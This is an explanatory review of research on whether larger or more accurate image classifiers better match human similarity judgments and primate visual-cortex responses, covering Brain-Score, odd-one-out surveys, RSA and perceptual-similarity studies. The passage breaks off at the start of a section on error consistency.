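# Whether scaling and benchmark accuracy make vision models more human-aligned

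## What is being measured, and why better models were expected to be more humanlike

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows. Classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A model's ImageNet accuracy is the share of test images for which it picks the correct label from 1,000 options. *Brain-Score* (Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues, 2018) gives an accuracy of about 58% for AlexNet, the neural network that began the current era of machine vision in 2012, and 85.4% for the best network six years later. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) tested several hundred networks on a version of ImageNet that people had also been tested on. Of these networks, 111 scored within the range of human accuracy and four scored above it.

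Human alignment is the degree to which a network's representations or responses match those of people, and none of those figures measures it. In vision research the term means only this similarity, although elsewhere in AI research "alignment" usually concerns a system's goals or values. A network that never mislabelled a picture would differ from people, who do make mistakes, and two networks with the same accuracy can make quite different mistakes.

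Scale is separate from both accuracy and alignment. It covers the number of parameters in a model (the values adjusted during training), the number of training images, and the amount of computation used in training. Among published models, larger ones trained on more data tend to be more accurate, so it is hard to tell from a survey of them whether a change in alignment is associated with scale or with accuracy.

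Researchers also distinguish between behavioural and neural alignment. Behavioural alignment is a network's agreement with people's judgments, errors or visual strategies, while neural alignment is the agreement between its internal activity and recordings from human or monkey visual cortex. One does not guarantee the other. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that many different internal processes can produce identical behaviour.

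### Architectures and training objectives

Most networks in this literature have one of two designs. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and it stacks many such layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called attention, which lets each patch draw information from any other.

Either design can be trained on different objectives, which are the quantities that training tries to improve. In supervised training, the network learns to predict labels that people attached to images. Self-supervised training needs no labels. In a common version, the network learns to treat two altered copies of the same photograph, cropped or recoloured, as alike. Image-text training, the method behind OpenAI's CLIP, teaches a network to match photographs to their captions.

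Whatever its design and objective, a network turns an image into a pattern of activity at each layer, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This list is the network's representation of the image at that layer, and most measures of alignment start from it.

### Comparing a network with people's judgments

The easiest measure to understand is the odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two. Participants do not rate similarity on a scale, so it does not matter if they would use the scale differently. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) uses 1.46 million of these choices, which an earlier team collected from 5,301 online workers using pictures of 1,854 kinds of object.

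A network does not pick an odd one out itself, so the researchers derive its choice from its representations, which are lists of numbers, one list per image. For each pair of images, they compute the cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose the images show a cat, a dog and a candelabra, and the similarities are 0.62 for cat and dog, 0.35 for cat and candelabra, and 0.30 for dog and candelabra. The cat and dog are the most similar pair, so the candelabra is the network's odd one out. If the human participant also picked the candelabra, the triplet counts as a match. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of all triplets that match.

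Random guessing would match one third of human choices. The best possible score is well below 100%, because people disagree about triplets with no obvious answer, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. Using 1,000 triplets with 25 human responses each, the team that gathered the data calculated that no model could match more than about 67.2% of individual choices. A network that scores 50% is therefore roughly halfway between chance and the best possible score.

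The measure ignores how much more similar the chosen pair is than the other pairs. If the cat-dog similarity had been 0.36 instead of 0.62, the network would have scored the same, even though it would have treated the cat as nearly as close to the candelabra as to the dog. The measure also ignores the reason for a choice, which might be shape, colour, use or meaning.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also score networks after fitting a linear probe, a learned matrix that multiplies every representation from the frozen network. To fit it, they turn similarities into probabilities. With the invented numbers above, the probability that cat and dog form the closest pair is e^0.62 / (e^0.62 + e^0.35 + e^0.30), or about 0.40, against 0.31 and 0.29 for the other pairs. They adjust the matrix to make the pairs that people chose as probable as possible, with a penalty on large entries, and then test it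 on objects not used in the fitting. A high score after probing shows that humanlike similarities can be recovered from the representation, but not that the network's own similarities are humanlike.

Other behavioural measures do not use similarity judgements. Error consistency measures whether a network and a person fail on the same images more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Feature importance maps mark the parts of an image that a person or a network relies on to recognise the object, and the score is the correlation between the person's map and the network's. Error consistency does not show how either one reached its answer, and importance maps show where the useful information is but not how the viewer interprets it.

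### Representational similarity analysis

Some studies collect similarity judgments by asking people to arrange pictures on a screen, with similar ones close together. The usual method for comparing such an arrangement with a network is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which works on whole sets of images. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the steps. The researcher takes the network's activity pattern for each image, computes the dissimilarity of every pair (often 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns), and enters the results in a square table with one row and one column per image. A set of 118 photographs, the size of one that Muttenthaler and colleagues used, gives 6,903 distinct pairs. The researcher then builds a second table for the other system, which can be a person, a brain area or another network,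 and correlates the two tables.

Nili and colleagues recommend a rank correlation for that last step. It scores a model on how well it orders the pairs from most to least alike, without assuming that the distances are proportional. That assumption would be hard to defend when one table comes from a brain scanner.

RSA has the advantage of requiring no fitting. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, chose it for that reason. Their models ranged from 99 units to 2.9 million, and estimating a separate weight from every unit to every brain response would have required far more data than they had. But RSA discards all detail about which unit or neuron does what. It also uses a network's features in their existing proportions, so a network that contains every feature the brain uses can still score poorly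 if it gives some of them too little weight.

### The ventral stream, and predicting its responses

Studies of neural alignment usually compare models with the ventral stream, the chain of cortical areas that supports object recognition in humans and other primates. Signals from the eye reach V1, whose neurons respond to edges at particular places and angles, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). IT neurons respond to objects and complex features, and keep much of their selectivity when an object moves, turns, changes size or appears against a new background. Human recordings mostly come from functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, while macaque recordings come from electrodes that detect the firing of single neurons or small groups of them.

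This activity is related to what people report. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* compared human similarity judgments with brain scans using representational similarity analysis (RSA). It found the closest correspondence in the ventral temporal and lateral occipital areas, which belong to the human counterpart of this system.

The most common score here is linear predictivity. For each recorded neuron or site, researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's units to the site's responses: y = Xw + ε, where y is the site's responses to a set of images, X is the network's activity for the same images, w is the weights and ε is the noise. They fit the weights on some of the images, predict the responses to the rest, and correlate the predictions with the measured responses. They usually take the median correlation over all sites in an area and report the score of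 the network's best layer.

A plain least-squares fit tends to fail because networks have too many units for the number of images. In *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded responses to 1,960 images and fitted on 80% of them (1,568), but two of their networks supplied 4,096 features per image. With more weights than images, countless settings of w can fit the training images perfectly and still predict new ones badly. Ridge regression deals with this by minimising ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖², where the second term penalises large weights and a higher λ keeps the mapping simpler. Schrimpf and colleagues use a related method, partial least squares, which first condenses the network's activity into 25 components.

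Because its weights are free, linear predictivity can amplify a faint feature and ignore a dominant one. Most of a network's activity could represent things that no IT neuron responds to, with little effect on its score. Cadieu and colleagues applied RSA to AlexNet and one other network before and after a linear fit to IT. Before the fit, there was a gap between the networks and IT that noise could not explain. After it, both networks matched IT as closely as one half of the recorded sites matched the other half. RSA and linear predictivity can therefore give different results for the same network and the same neurons. There are further doubts about both measures. For example, *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found that a standard pipeline makes very different models look equally brainlike.

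### The noise ceiling

A neuron does not fire identically each time a monkey sees the same picture. No model can predict this variation, so even a perfect model's correlation with the recorded responses would be below 1. The noise ceiling estimates the highest score a perfect model could reach on a given set of data. For a single neuron, researchers commonly split the responses to repeated presentations into halves and measure how well one half predicts the other. For a group of people, Nili and colleagues calculate an upper and a lower bound on the ceiling. The upper bound correlates each person's dissimilarity table with the average of everyone's tables, which gives too high a value because the average includes that person's own table. The lower bound uses the average of everyone else's tables and errs on the low side.

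The noise ceiling shows whether the model or noise in the data is limiting the score. If the best model scores well below the ceiling, a better model is possible. If it has reached the ceiling, only more or cleaner recordings could show what is still wrong with it.

The ceilings in *Brain-Score* were 0.892 for V4, 0.817 for IT and 0.497 for behaviour. The two neural ceilings reflect only how consistently each neuron responds to the same image. They leave out differences between monkeys, which a single model can hardly be expected to capture. Accounting for those differences would lower the ceilings, but recordings from two monkeys were not enough to estimate by how much. Schrimpf and colleagues acknowledge that an apparent plateau among models might come from the data. Papers also differ in whether they divide by the ceiling and whether they report correlations or percentages of variance,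 so scores from different studies are rarely directly comparable.

### Where the expectation came from

The belief that models with better object recognition are better models of the brain goes back largely to one experiment, reported in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014). Activity in inferior temporal (IT) cortex supports accurate recognition, so any model that reproduced IT perfectly would have to recognise objects well. But a model might also recognise objects well by a quite different route, so Yamins, Hong and colleagues set out to test whether models that recognise objects well also reproduce IT activity.

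They showed macaques 5,760 images of animals, boats, cars, chairs, faces, fruits, planes and tables, in varied positions and poses on unrelated backgrounds, and recorded from 168 sites in IT. They then tested thousands of small convolutional networks, one to three layers deep, on the same images, measuring how well the networks categorised the objects and how well their outputs linearly predicted IT responses. The correlation between the two measures was 0.55 across 2,016 networks with random settings, and 0.78 across 2,043 networks whose settings a search procedure had tuned for categorisation without using neural data. The best network tuned for categorisation predicted IT responses as well as the best network from another group tuned directly to predict them.

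If the trend held, a network that performed better would also predict neural responses better. Yamins and colleagues therefore built a deeper network, choosing its structure on a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds. It matched the recognition performance of the recorded IT population and predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. Its next-to-last layer predicted 51.7% of the explainable variance in V4. The V4 result is perhaps more impressive, because V4 neurons are only weakly selective for category and the network had not been optimized to resemble them. Across all the models, old and new, Yamins and colleagues report a correlation of 0.87 between performance and neural prediction.

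As a control, Yamins and colleagues also scored an "ideal observer", a hypothetical model that categorizes every image correctly. It predicted IT better than chance but significantly worse than their network did, so accuracy alone did not explain how well the network predicted IT. They claimed the link between performance and IT only "within a biologically appropriate model class", meaning layered networks roughly modeled on the ventral stream. Later networks were far larger and more varied.

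Cadieu and colleagues found similar evidence the same year. They tested how easily a classifier could read an object's category from a network, after adding noise to the network and using fewer of its units to match the limits of the electrodes. The better of two ImageNet networks equalled the IT sites. Both networks also predicted IT responses better than the network from Yamins and colleagues, and about as well as V4 neurons did. But the networks and V4 differed in which IT sites they predicted well, with a site-by-site correlation of only 0.48, so they may capture different parts of what IT does.

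Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte reached a similar conclusion using RSA, with human as well as monkey data. They compared 37 model representations with IT responses to 96 images, and the models that categorised better also resembled IT more. AlexNet resembled IT most. Its best layer correlated at 0.24 with human IT, compared with 0.17 for 27 older models combined. This was just below the noise ceiling, which they estimated at between 0.26 and 0.48. AlexNet reached that range only after they recombined and reweighted its features to emphasise distinctions such as animate versus inanimate.

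By the end of 2014, evidence from two methods and two species supported the expectation. It was also plausible in principle. If evolution and development shaped the ventral stream to recognise objects, then an engineer who trains a network to recognise objects is solving the same problem under some of the same constraints, and might well arrive at a similar solution. Linsley, Feng and Serre describe a mood in which people expected discoveries about biology to follow as a by-product of engineering. On this view, training a network to be accurate would be enough to make it humanlike.

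### Brain-Score and the first sign of trouble

*Brain-Score* tested this more widely in 2018. Schrimpf and colleagues set up a public platform where anyone could submit a network, and scored each network on three things: linear predictivity for 88 sites in V4, linear predictivity for 168 sites in IT, and agreement with people on which images are hard. For the behavioural score, 1,472 online participants saw each picture for a tenth of a second and then chose between two object names. The overall Brain-Score was the unweighted average of the three. It did not include ImageNet accuracy, and this did not change as the platform grew, according to *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024).

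Among models below 70% accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy correlated at 0.92 with Brain-Score's three-part average. This figure is sometimes misreported as the correlation with IT alone, for instance in a footnote in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023). For IT alone, across all models, the text of *Brain-Score* gives 0.80 and the plot beside it 0.72. The group below 70% also included many small networks that the Brain-Score team had built and saved at various stages of training, so the 0.92 partly reflects the fact that half-trained networks do worse on both measures than trained ones.

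Above 70% ImageNet accuracy, there was no significant correlation between accuracy and Brain-Score. The most accurate network in the set, PNASNet, labelled 82.9% of ImageNet correctly but came 13th on Brain-Score, while the top-ranked network, DenseNet-169, labelled 75.9% correctly. The best of the team's own small networks had an ImageNet accuracy of just under 48%, and it scored 0.592 on IT and 0.652 on V4, compared with PNASNet's 0.590 and 0.644. PNASNet was 35 points more accurate but scored no higher in either brain area. Its higher overall score came entirely from behaviour, where it scored 0.351 against the small network's 0.256.

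Behavioural scores followed accuracy much more closely, with a correlation of 0.93 over all models, but this link also seemed to weaken among the most accurate models. About 4% of the test items were markedly easier for PNASNet than for people, which lowered its score, although it would count in the model's favour on an engineering benchmark. The models still had room to improve, since the best scores were 0.672 for V4, 0.606 for IT and 0.389 for behaviour, all clearly below their ceilings.

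These results left several possibilities open. Alignment might keep rising with accuracy and scale, in which case the plateau above 70% accuracy came from limited data and a narrow choice of models. It might level off, or it might fall, as Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues later reported for IT. Or alignment might depend on something else that happens to vary with accuracy and scale. Muttenthaler and colleagues, working with human similarity judgments, point to the training images and the training objective. The answer may differ between monkey neurons and human judgments about objects.

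## Surveys of existing models: human similarity judgments

Anyone can download hundreds of trained vision networks, so the easiest way to find out whether progress makes networks more humanlike is to look for a trend across many of them. For judgments of how alike two objects are, the usual reference is the survey by Muttenthaler and colleagues. They found almost no relationship between how well a network matches human judgments and its ImageNet accuracy, and none with its size. The accuracy result has held up fairly well. The size result is less certain because it is based on fewer networks and several other surveys contradict it.

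### Seventy-eight networks and three sets of judgments

The survey covers 78 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 49% to 89%. Most were trained on ImageNet's labels. Seven are self-supervised, ten are image-text models such as CLIP, and one is a very large vision transformer that Google trained on JFT-3B, its private collection of about three billion labelled images. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each network's odd-one-out choices with people's, first using the network's own similarities and then after fitting a linear probe. Random guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time, and the ceiling is 67.2%.

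With the networks' own similarities, ImageNet accuracy correlated with odd-one-out accuracy at r = 0.099, accounting for about 1% of the variation between networks. After probing, the correlation was 0.222, or about 5% of the variation. Among the image-text models, the correlation was negative before probing and slightly positive afterwards. A plot of parameter counts for a subset of the ImageNet-trained networks showed no relationship between size and odd-one-out accuracy.

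A more accurate network can match human similarity judgments less closely. AlexNet labels 56.5% of ImageNet correctly and CLIP's largest vision transformer labels 83.9%, but AlexNet's raw similarities matched 50.5% of human choices, while CLIP's matched 46.7%. After probing, AlexNet matched 53.8% and CLIP matched 60.6%. The CLIP network evidently held more of the information behind people's choices, but its raw similarities gave that information too little weight.

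Muttenthaler and colleagues used a second task to check whether the odd-one-out task is a poor way to detect differences between networks. They drew 50,000 sets of three images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small labelled photographs. Each set had two images from one of the dataset's 20 broad categories and a third from another, so the labels determined the right answer without any human judgment. Accuracy on this task had a correlation of 0.70 with ImageNet accuracy. Networks that classify better are therefore better at finding the odd one out when category labels determine it, but hardly better at finding the one that people would choose.

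The result also holds on two other datasets, for which groups of 20 people arranged photographs on a screen by similarity. One dataset used 118 images and the other 144. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared these arrangements with the networks using representational similarity analysis, and again found no correlation between this match and accuracy among ImageNet models. The linear probe improved the match on both datasets, although it was trained only on the odd-one-out data, so it must have learned something fairly general about human similarity judgments.

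### Comparisons that change one thing at a time

The networks differ in too many ways for a correlation across all of them to show which difference matters, so the paper's argument relies mostly on comparisons within smaller groups of networks that share most of their features.

One group consists of copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on ImageNet with different objectives. The standard objective, softmax cross-entropy, gave an odd-one-out accuracy of 50.9%. A version that compares directions and ignores the length of the network's output reached 52.8%. Label smoothing lowered the score to 45.8%. It trains the network to assign slightly less than full certainty to the right label and the same small share to every wrong label, however similar that label is to the right one. This might well blur the relations between categories, though the survey does not test this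 explanation. The three networks differed by seven points in odd-one-out accuracy but only one point in ImageNet accuracy, which ranged from 76.9% to 77.9%.

A second group instead varies the architecture, with 16 networks all trained with the standard objective and similar settings. Their ImageNet accuracy ranged from 71.7% for a small network meant for phones to 80.8% for NASNet-Large. After probing, they all scored between 55.0% and 56.1% on the odd-one-out task, a spread of about one point compared with nine points on ImageNet.

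The third group is the self-supervised networks, all of them ResNet-50s. Contrastive and non-contrastive methods both train a network to match altered copies of the same photograph, but contrastive methods also push the representations of different photographs apart. The two contrastive networks, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, scored 47.3% and 47.9%. Two of the three non-contrastive ones, Barlow Twins and SwAV, scored 42.4% and 42.3%, despite higher ImageNet accuracy. Muttenthaler and colleagues infer that pushing different images apart improves alignment. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only five methods, which also differ in other ways.

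*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* provides similar evidence about training objectives from a separate experiment with natural scenes. It compares networks with the same architecture, training images and random seeds. Those trained to reproduce a language model's embeddings (its numerical representations of text) matched human similarity judgments better than those trained on category labels.

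### What larger and more varied training data adds

Training data made the biggest difference. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested several vision transformers in two versions, one trained on standard ImageNet and the other on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many images and many more categories. With the larger dataset, odd-one-out accuracy after probing rose from 50.5% to 56.5% for a medium-sized transformer and by about eight points for a small one. The largest transformer did not improve, scoring 51.4% with ImageNet and 51.3% with ImageNet-21K. This comparison cannot separate the effect of more images from that of more categories.

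The image-text models and the JFT-3B transformer did best, scoring about 60% to 61.5% after probing. No network trained only on standard ImageNet reached 57%. Large and varied data seem to be enough, even without captions, since the JFT-3B transformer learned from labels alone and scored 61.2%, the same as BASIC-L, the best of the image-text models.

The researchers used VICE to judge how much the networks could still improve. VICE is a statistical model that assigns each object a position on 45 dimensions, such as how animal-like or food-like it is. It learns these positions from human choices, not from images, so it cannot handle new objects. VICE matched about 64% of human choices. The best vision networks were about three percentage points below VICE and six below the ceiling.

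Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data would close that gap, because the image-text models they tested scored almost the same despite training on anywhere from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. But those models also differed in architecture and size, and one was trained on labelled data as well as captions, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of increasing the amount of data alone.

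### Some concepts are harder than others

An average over all triplets hides large differences between kinds of object. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept only the triplets that VICE predicted correctly, which raised the best possible score to 100%, and sorted them by the dimension that best explained why two of the objects belonged together.

Before probing, no type of network was best on every dimension. Some of the ImageNet-trained ResNets did best on a vehicle dimension, where the image-text models were among the worst. The ImageNet-trained networks did worst on an animal dimension. After probing, the image-text models and the JFT-3B transformer led on almost every dimension, with an especially wide margin for sports equipment.

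Dimensions for animals and food were easy to recover from most networks, but those for sports and royal objects were hard, particularly for networks trained on ImageNet. This may be because the harder dimensions depend on knowledge that is not visible in a photograph. For example, a crown and a throne look different, but people group them because of who uses them. In general, the dimensions that mattered more to people's choices were easier to recover with a linear fit.

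Noise in the human data cannot explain all of these failures. Even on triplets where VICE predicted that people would nearly always agree, ImageNet-trained networks made many errors, while the image-text models and the JFT-3B transformer made almost none.

### Trends that the pooled correlation hides

Accuracy and size could still affect alignment with human judgments within a family of similar networks, even with a correlation near zero across all 78 networks. Alignment could rise with accuracy or size in some families and fall in others, or differences between families could hide a small trend within each one. The survey's appendix gives enough scores to check.

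| Family, from smallest to largest | ImageNet accuracy | Odd-one-out accuracy after probing |
|---|---|---|
| Five CLIP ResNets | 73.3% to 83.6% | 59.9% to 61.1%, rising at every step |
| Three CLIP vision transformers | 76.1% to 83.9% | 60.5%, 60.7%, 60.6% |
| Eight EfficientNets | 77.7% to 84.1% | 50.8% to 52.4%, unevenly |
| ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, shared training settings | 76.9% to 79.3% | about 56.0% for all three |
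| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, publicly released versions | 69.8% to 82.3% | 55.0%, 55.3%, 53.7%, 52.1%, 50.7% |

The CLIP ResNets get more humanlike as they get larger, while the publicly released ResNets get less humanlike beyond 34 layers. This decline is probably not a general effect of depth, because ResNets with the same numbers of layers but different training settings stay about equally humanlike as they get deeper. Of the two versions of ResNet-50, the one with higher ImageNet accuracy (80.9% against 76.9%) is less humanlike. Whatever changes raised its accuracy seem to have also lowered its alignment.

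Across the 16 architectures with a shared objective, ImageNet accuracy also correlates with odd-one-out accuracy after probing, with a coefficient of about 0.74 calculated from the published scores. But each additional point of ImageNet accuracy goes with only about a tenth of a point of odd-one-out accuracy. If that trend continued to perfect ImageNet classification, odd-one-out accuracy would reach roughly 58%, still below that of the weakest CLIP model.

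Accuracy does have some effect, but it looks small. The effect of model size is harder to judge. The one family of image-text models with five sizes improved by just over a point from smallest to largest, and the survey has no comparable series for other kinds of large-scale training. The best networks also differ from the rest in several ways at once, including the number and variety of training images, the training objective and often network size. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that using ready-made networks limits what they can conclude.

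### Two surveys in which larger networks did better

In *Words are all you need?*, Marjieh, van Rijn and colleagues (2022) took 569 networks from a public library and correlated each network's similarities for pairs of images with people's similarity ratings. The images were three sets of 120 photographs, one each of animals, furniture and vegetables, and the ratings covered all 7,140 pairs in each set. Across networks, agreement with people correlated at 0.39 with the logarithm of parameter count and at 0.26 with ImageNet accuracy.

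Both correlations are statistically significant, but with hundreds of networks even weak correlations can be. Size accounts for about 15% of the variation and accuracy for about 7%. One of the clear exceptions was BEiT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images, which was very accurate on ImageNet but matched human ratings poorly. Marjieh and colleagues did not separate size from training data or objective, and larger networks in public libraries often come with more training data. Their correlation for accuracy is close to the 0.222 that Muttenthaler and colleagues found after probing, so the two surveys really disagree only about size.

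Marjieh and colleagues also predicted similarity ratings from text alone. They asked people to describe each photograph, ran the descriptions through a language model, and compared the outputs. On average, these predictions were more accurate than the vision networks', and combining the two sources worked best, so the vision networks were evidently missing some of what people express in words.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, tested alignment on tasks where people learn from what they see, which is more demanding than comparing objects. In one task, 91 participants delivered 120 pictured gifts, each to one of two dinosaurs, and had to work out from feedback which dinosaur liked what. The hidden rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the object was. In the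 other task, 82 participants chose between two pictures in each of 60 trials, and each picture's points depended on one of the same three properties. No picture appeared twice, so participants had to generalise.

The researchers then tested 86 neural networks, some of them language models, on the same task. Before each trial, they fitted a linear model to a network's representations of the earlier pictures and their outcomes, and used it to predict the next outcome. A network scored well if these predictions helped explain participants' choices, including their mistakes.

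CLIP models took the top seven places in the first task and the top six in the second. Among the vision networks, alignment with human choices had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the number of training images and 0.48 with parameter count. Demircan and colleagues call training-set size a core determinant of alignment and note that their result for parameters contradicts the earlier survey. They suggest that learning tasks require more from a representation than similarity judgments do.

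That may be right, but the disagreement has two other possible explanations. Demircan and colleagues fitted a new linear model to each participant's experience, which can pick out a useful feature even if it contributes little to the network's overall similarities. Their scores are therefore more comparable to Muttenthaler and colleagues' probed results than to the unprobed ones. They also pooled networks trained in very different ways. The CLIP models were trained on between 400 million and 2 billion images, so the correlation with the amount of data could partly reflect CLIP's training method.

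Demircan and colleagues compared networks of equal size, all trained on the same 15 million captioned images. Networks trained with CLIP's objective always predicted people's behavior better than those trained with SimCLR's, and networks trained with both did best. So CLIP's advantage does not come only from the amount of data. They point out that the comparison is still imperfect, because CLIP's captions give a network information that SimCLR's additional crops of the same photograph do not.

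Across networks, scores on the learning tasks and on similarity judgments correlated at 0.54 before probing and 0.61 after it. Some overlap was inevitable because the tasks' hidden rules came from a model of the odd-one-out data. With an independent set of similarity ratings, the correlation fell to 0.35.

### Judgments of distorted images

All the judgments so far, such as whether a dog is more like a cat or a candelabra, concern meaning to some degree. Researchers who develop image compression or enhancement want to know how visible a change is to a human viewer. This low-level perceptual similarity concerns blur, noise, contrast and colour, usually in two versions of the same picture. A network might represent one kind of similarity well and the other badly.

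Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022), in *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, studied the low-level kind. They used a dataset called BAPPS, in which people see a small patch of a photograph and two distorted versions of it, and choose the version closer to the original. For a network, the distance between two patches is the sum over several layers of

(1 / HW) Σ ‖ŷ₀ − ŷ₁‖²

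where ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ are the normalised activity for the two patches at one position in the layer, H and W are the layer's height and width, and Σ adds up all the positions. The network "chooses" the version at the smaller distance. If four out of five people preferred that version, the network gets 0.8 for the item; if it chose the other version, it gets 0.2. The average, multiplied by 100, is the Perceptual Score. An untrained network scores 64.3 and the human ceiling is 73.9, so differences of a point or two are substantial.

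AlexNet had a Perceptual Score of 68.9, and every modern network of standard design scored lower. Among these, the more accurate networks tended to score worse: ResNet-18, with an accuracy of 52.0%, scored 68.5, and EfficientNet-B5, with 66.3%, scored 67.2. (The accuracies are low because the researchers trained their own networks on very small images, to match the patches.) Much shallower networks scored better, down to six layers, and ResNet-6 beat AlexNet with 69.1. With even fewer layers, both accuracy and Perceptual Score fell. Above the accuracy at which the Perceptual Score peaked, the two had a correlation of −0.84.

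Kumar and colleagues trained 722 networks, varying depth, width, training time and other settings one at a time. In most of these series, the Perceptual Score rose with accuracy at first and then fell. Training time had the largest effect. ResNet-200 scored 67.6 after full training but 69.5 with early stopping. Because the researchers trained the networks themselves, the decline cannot come from an odd selection of published models.

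The cause of the decline in Perceptual Scores is still unknown. The researchers tested whether good classifiers score lower because they learn to ignore distortions such as blur, but how strongly a network reacted to distortions did not predict its Perceptual Score. They also tried other distance measures, the best single layer, fewer categories and several further ideas, and none accounted for the decline. Training a linear layer on human responses cut ResNet-6's lead over ResNet-200 from 1.5 points to 0.8.

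Vision transformers show a similar pattern. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with human ratings of 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths. Larger transformers agreed less with people, as did transformers that were shown each training image more often. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million had little effect when the total number of image presentations stayed the same.

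*Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (2025) tests networks on contrast, including whether one pattern makes another harder to see. Agreement with people varied widely and appeared unrelated to a network's complexity or its performance on higher-level tasks. Some networks matched people closely on clearly visible patterns, but few did so on patterns near the limit of visibility.

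Muttenthaler and colleagues note that small networks and their intermediate layers tend to be best at predicting human similarity judgments of distorted images, while final layers are best at predicting odd-one-out choices. Demircan and colleagues found no correlation between models' scores on their learning tasks and scores on a fine-grained visual similarity task. The decline on distorted images is therefore not good evidence that better classifiers represent objects in a less human way.

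### Newer networks

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) includes some newer networks than the 2022 surveys. The study is mainly about training networks on human judgments, but it also reports how standard networks scored, before any such training, on a new set of odd-one-out choices called Levels. The 473 participants judged three kinds of triplet: coarse ones that mixed very different categories, fine ones from within a single category, and "class-boundary" ones that tested whether participants could tell where one category ended and another began.

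On the class-boundary triplets, supervised classifiers and image-text models matched people 82% to 94% of the time, near or above the human ceiling of 89.2%. On the coarse triplets, a supervised vision transformer matched people only 36.1% of the time, barely better than chance. The best standard network, the self-supervised DINOv2, reached 57.4%, where the human ceiling was 61.9%.

These results suggest why ImageNet accuracy predicts so little about how well a model matches human similarity judgments. Training rewards a classifier for separating categories, but not for placing lizards nearer to dogs than to plants, so its accuracy can improve without its arrangement of categories becoming more human. In one of the standard transformers, lizards lay close to some plants and fruits, apparently because of shared colours, textures and backgrounds.

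Newer networks seem to have the same problem. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared six vision transformers, including DINOv3 and the image-text model SigLIP, and also found that agreement with people was generally lower for coarse distinctions than for fine ones. It describes fine-grained agreement as uniformly high across networks, which does not fit the Levels data, where most standard networks scored 46% to 58% on the fine triplets against a ceiling of 65.9%. The discrepancy may come from the word "fine-grained", which can refer either to small visual differences or to the relations between two breeds of dog.

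Older designs also remain competitive on some tests. In *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, two networks based on VGG, a 2014 design, tended to predict similarity judgments best across six image categories, but networks with higher benchmark accuracy did better in some categories, including fruit and furniture.

General-purpose models that accept both images and text have done only somewhat better. On Levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision networks. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, a 2026 paper on comparing images under a text prompt, reports 62.0% accuracy for Gemini 3.1 Pro on a different odd-one-out test. That figure is not comparable with the 67.2% ceiling, which comes from different images and participants.

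*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) has the clearest recent evidence against the early finding on size. In most of its model families, larger networks agreed more with people, both on odd-one-out choices and on choices between two images. A correlation pooled across families can easily hide this trend. Agreement also rose with size among the CLIP ResNets. Together with the results of Marjieh and colleagues and Demircan and colleagues, this makes it hard to defend "size has no effect" as a general rule. A modest benefit that depends on the training data and objective fits the evidence better.

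Part of the remaining gap may come from the way these studies derive a network's choices. They give each pair of images one fixed similarity, whereas people's judgments depend on context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse pulling a cart. When a picture of a deer was shown beside them, people picked the canoe as the odd one out, because the deer drew attention to the animals. A model with fixed similarities grouped the two vehicles and picked the dog. Letting the context image change how much each feature counted improved odd-one-out accuracy by up to 15% over a fixed-similarity model. The improvement appeared in DINOv2, SigLIP and a supervised transformer, so a larger network of the same kind would probably still have benefited from it.

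## Surveys of existing models: errors and the image regions models rely on

Other surveys compare how people and networks recognise objects, rather than how they judge similarity, and their results seem to conflict. On some kinds of distorted image, networks trained on much more data make errors more like people's. On ordinary photographs, though, the most accurate networks rely less on the parts of the image that people find important. Both results could be right, because a network can fail on the same pictures as a person for different reasons.

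### Error consistency

Two observers who are usually right will agree on most images even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this by measuring error consistency with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's answers:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

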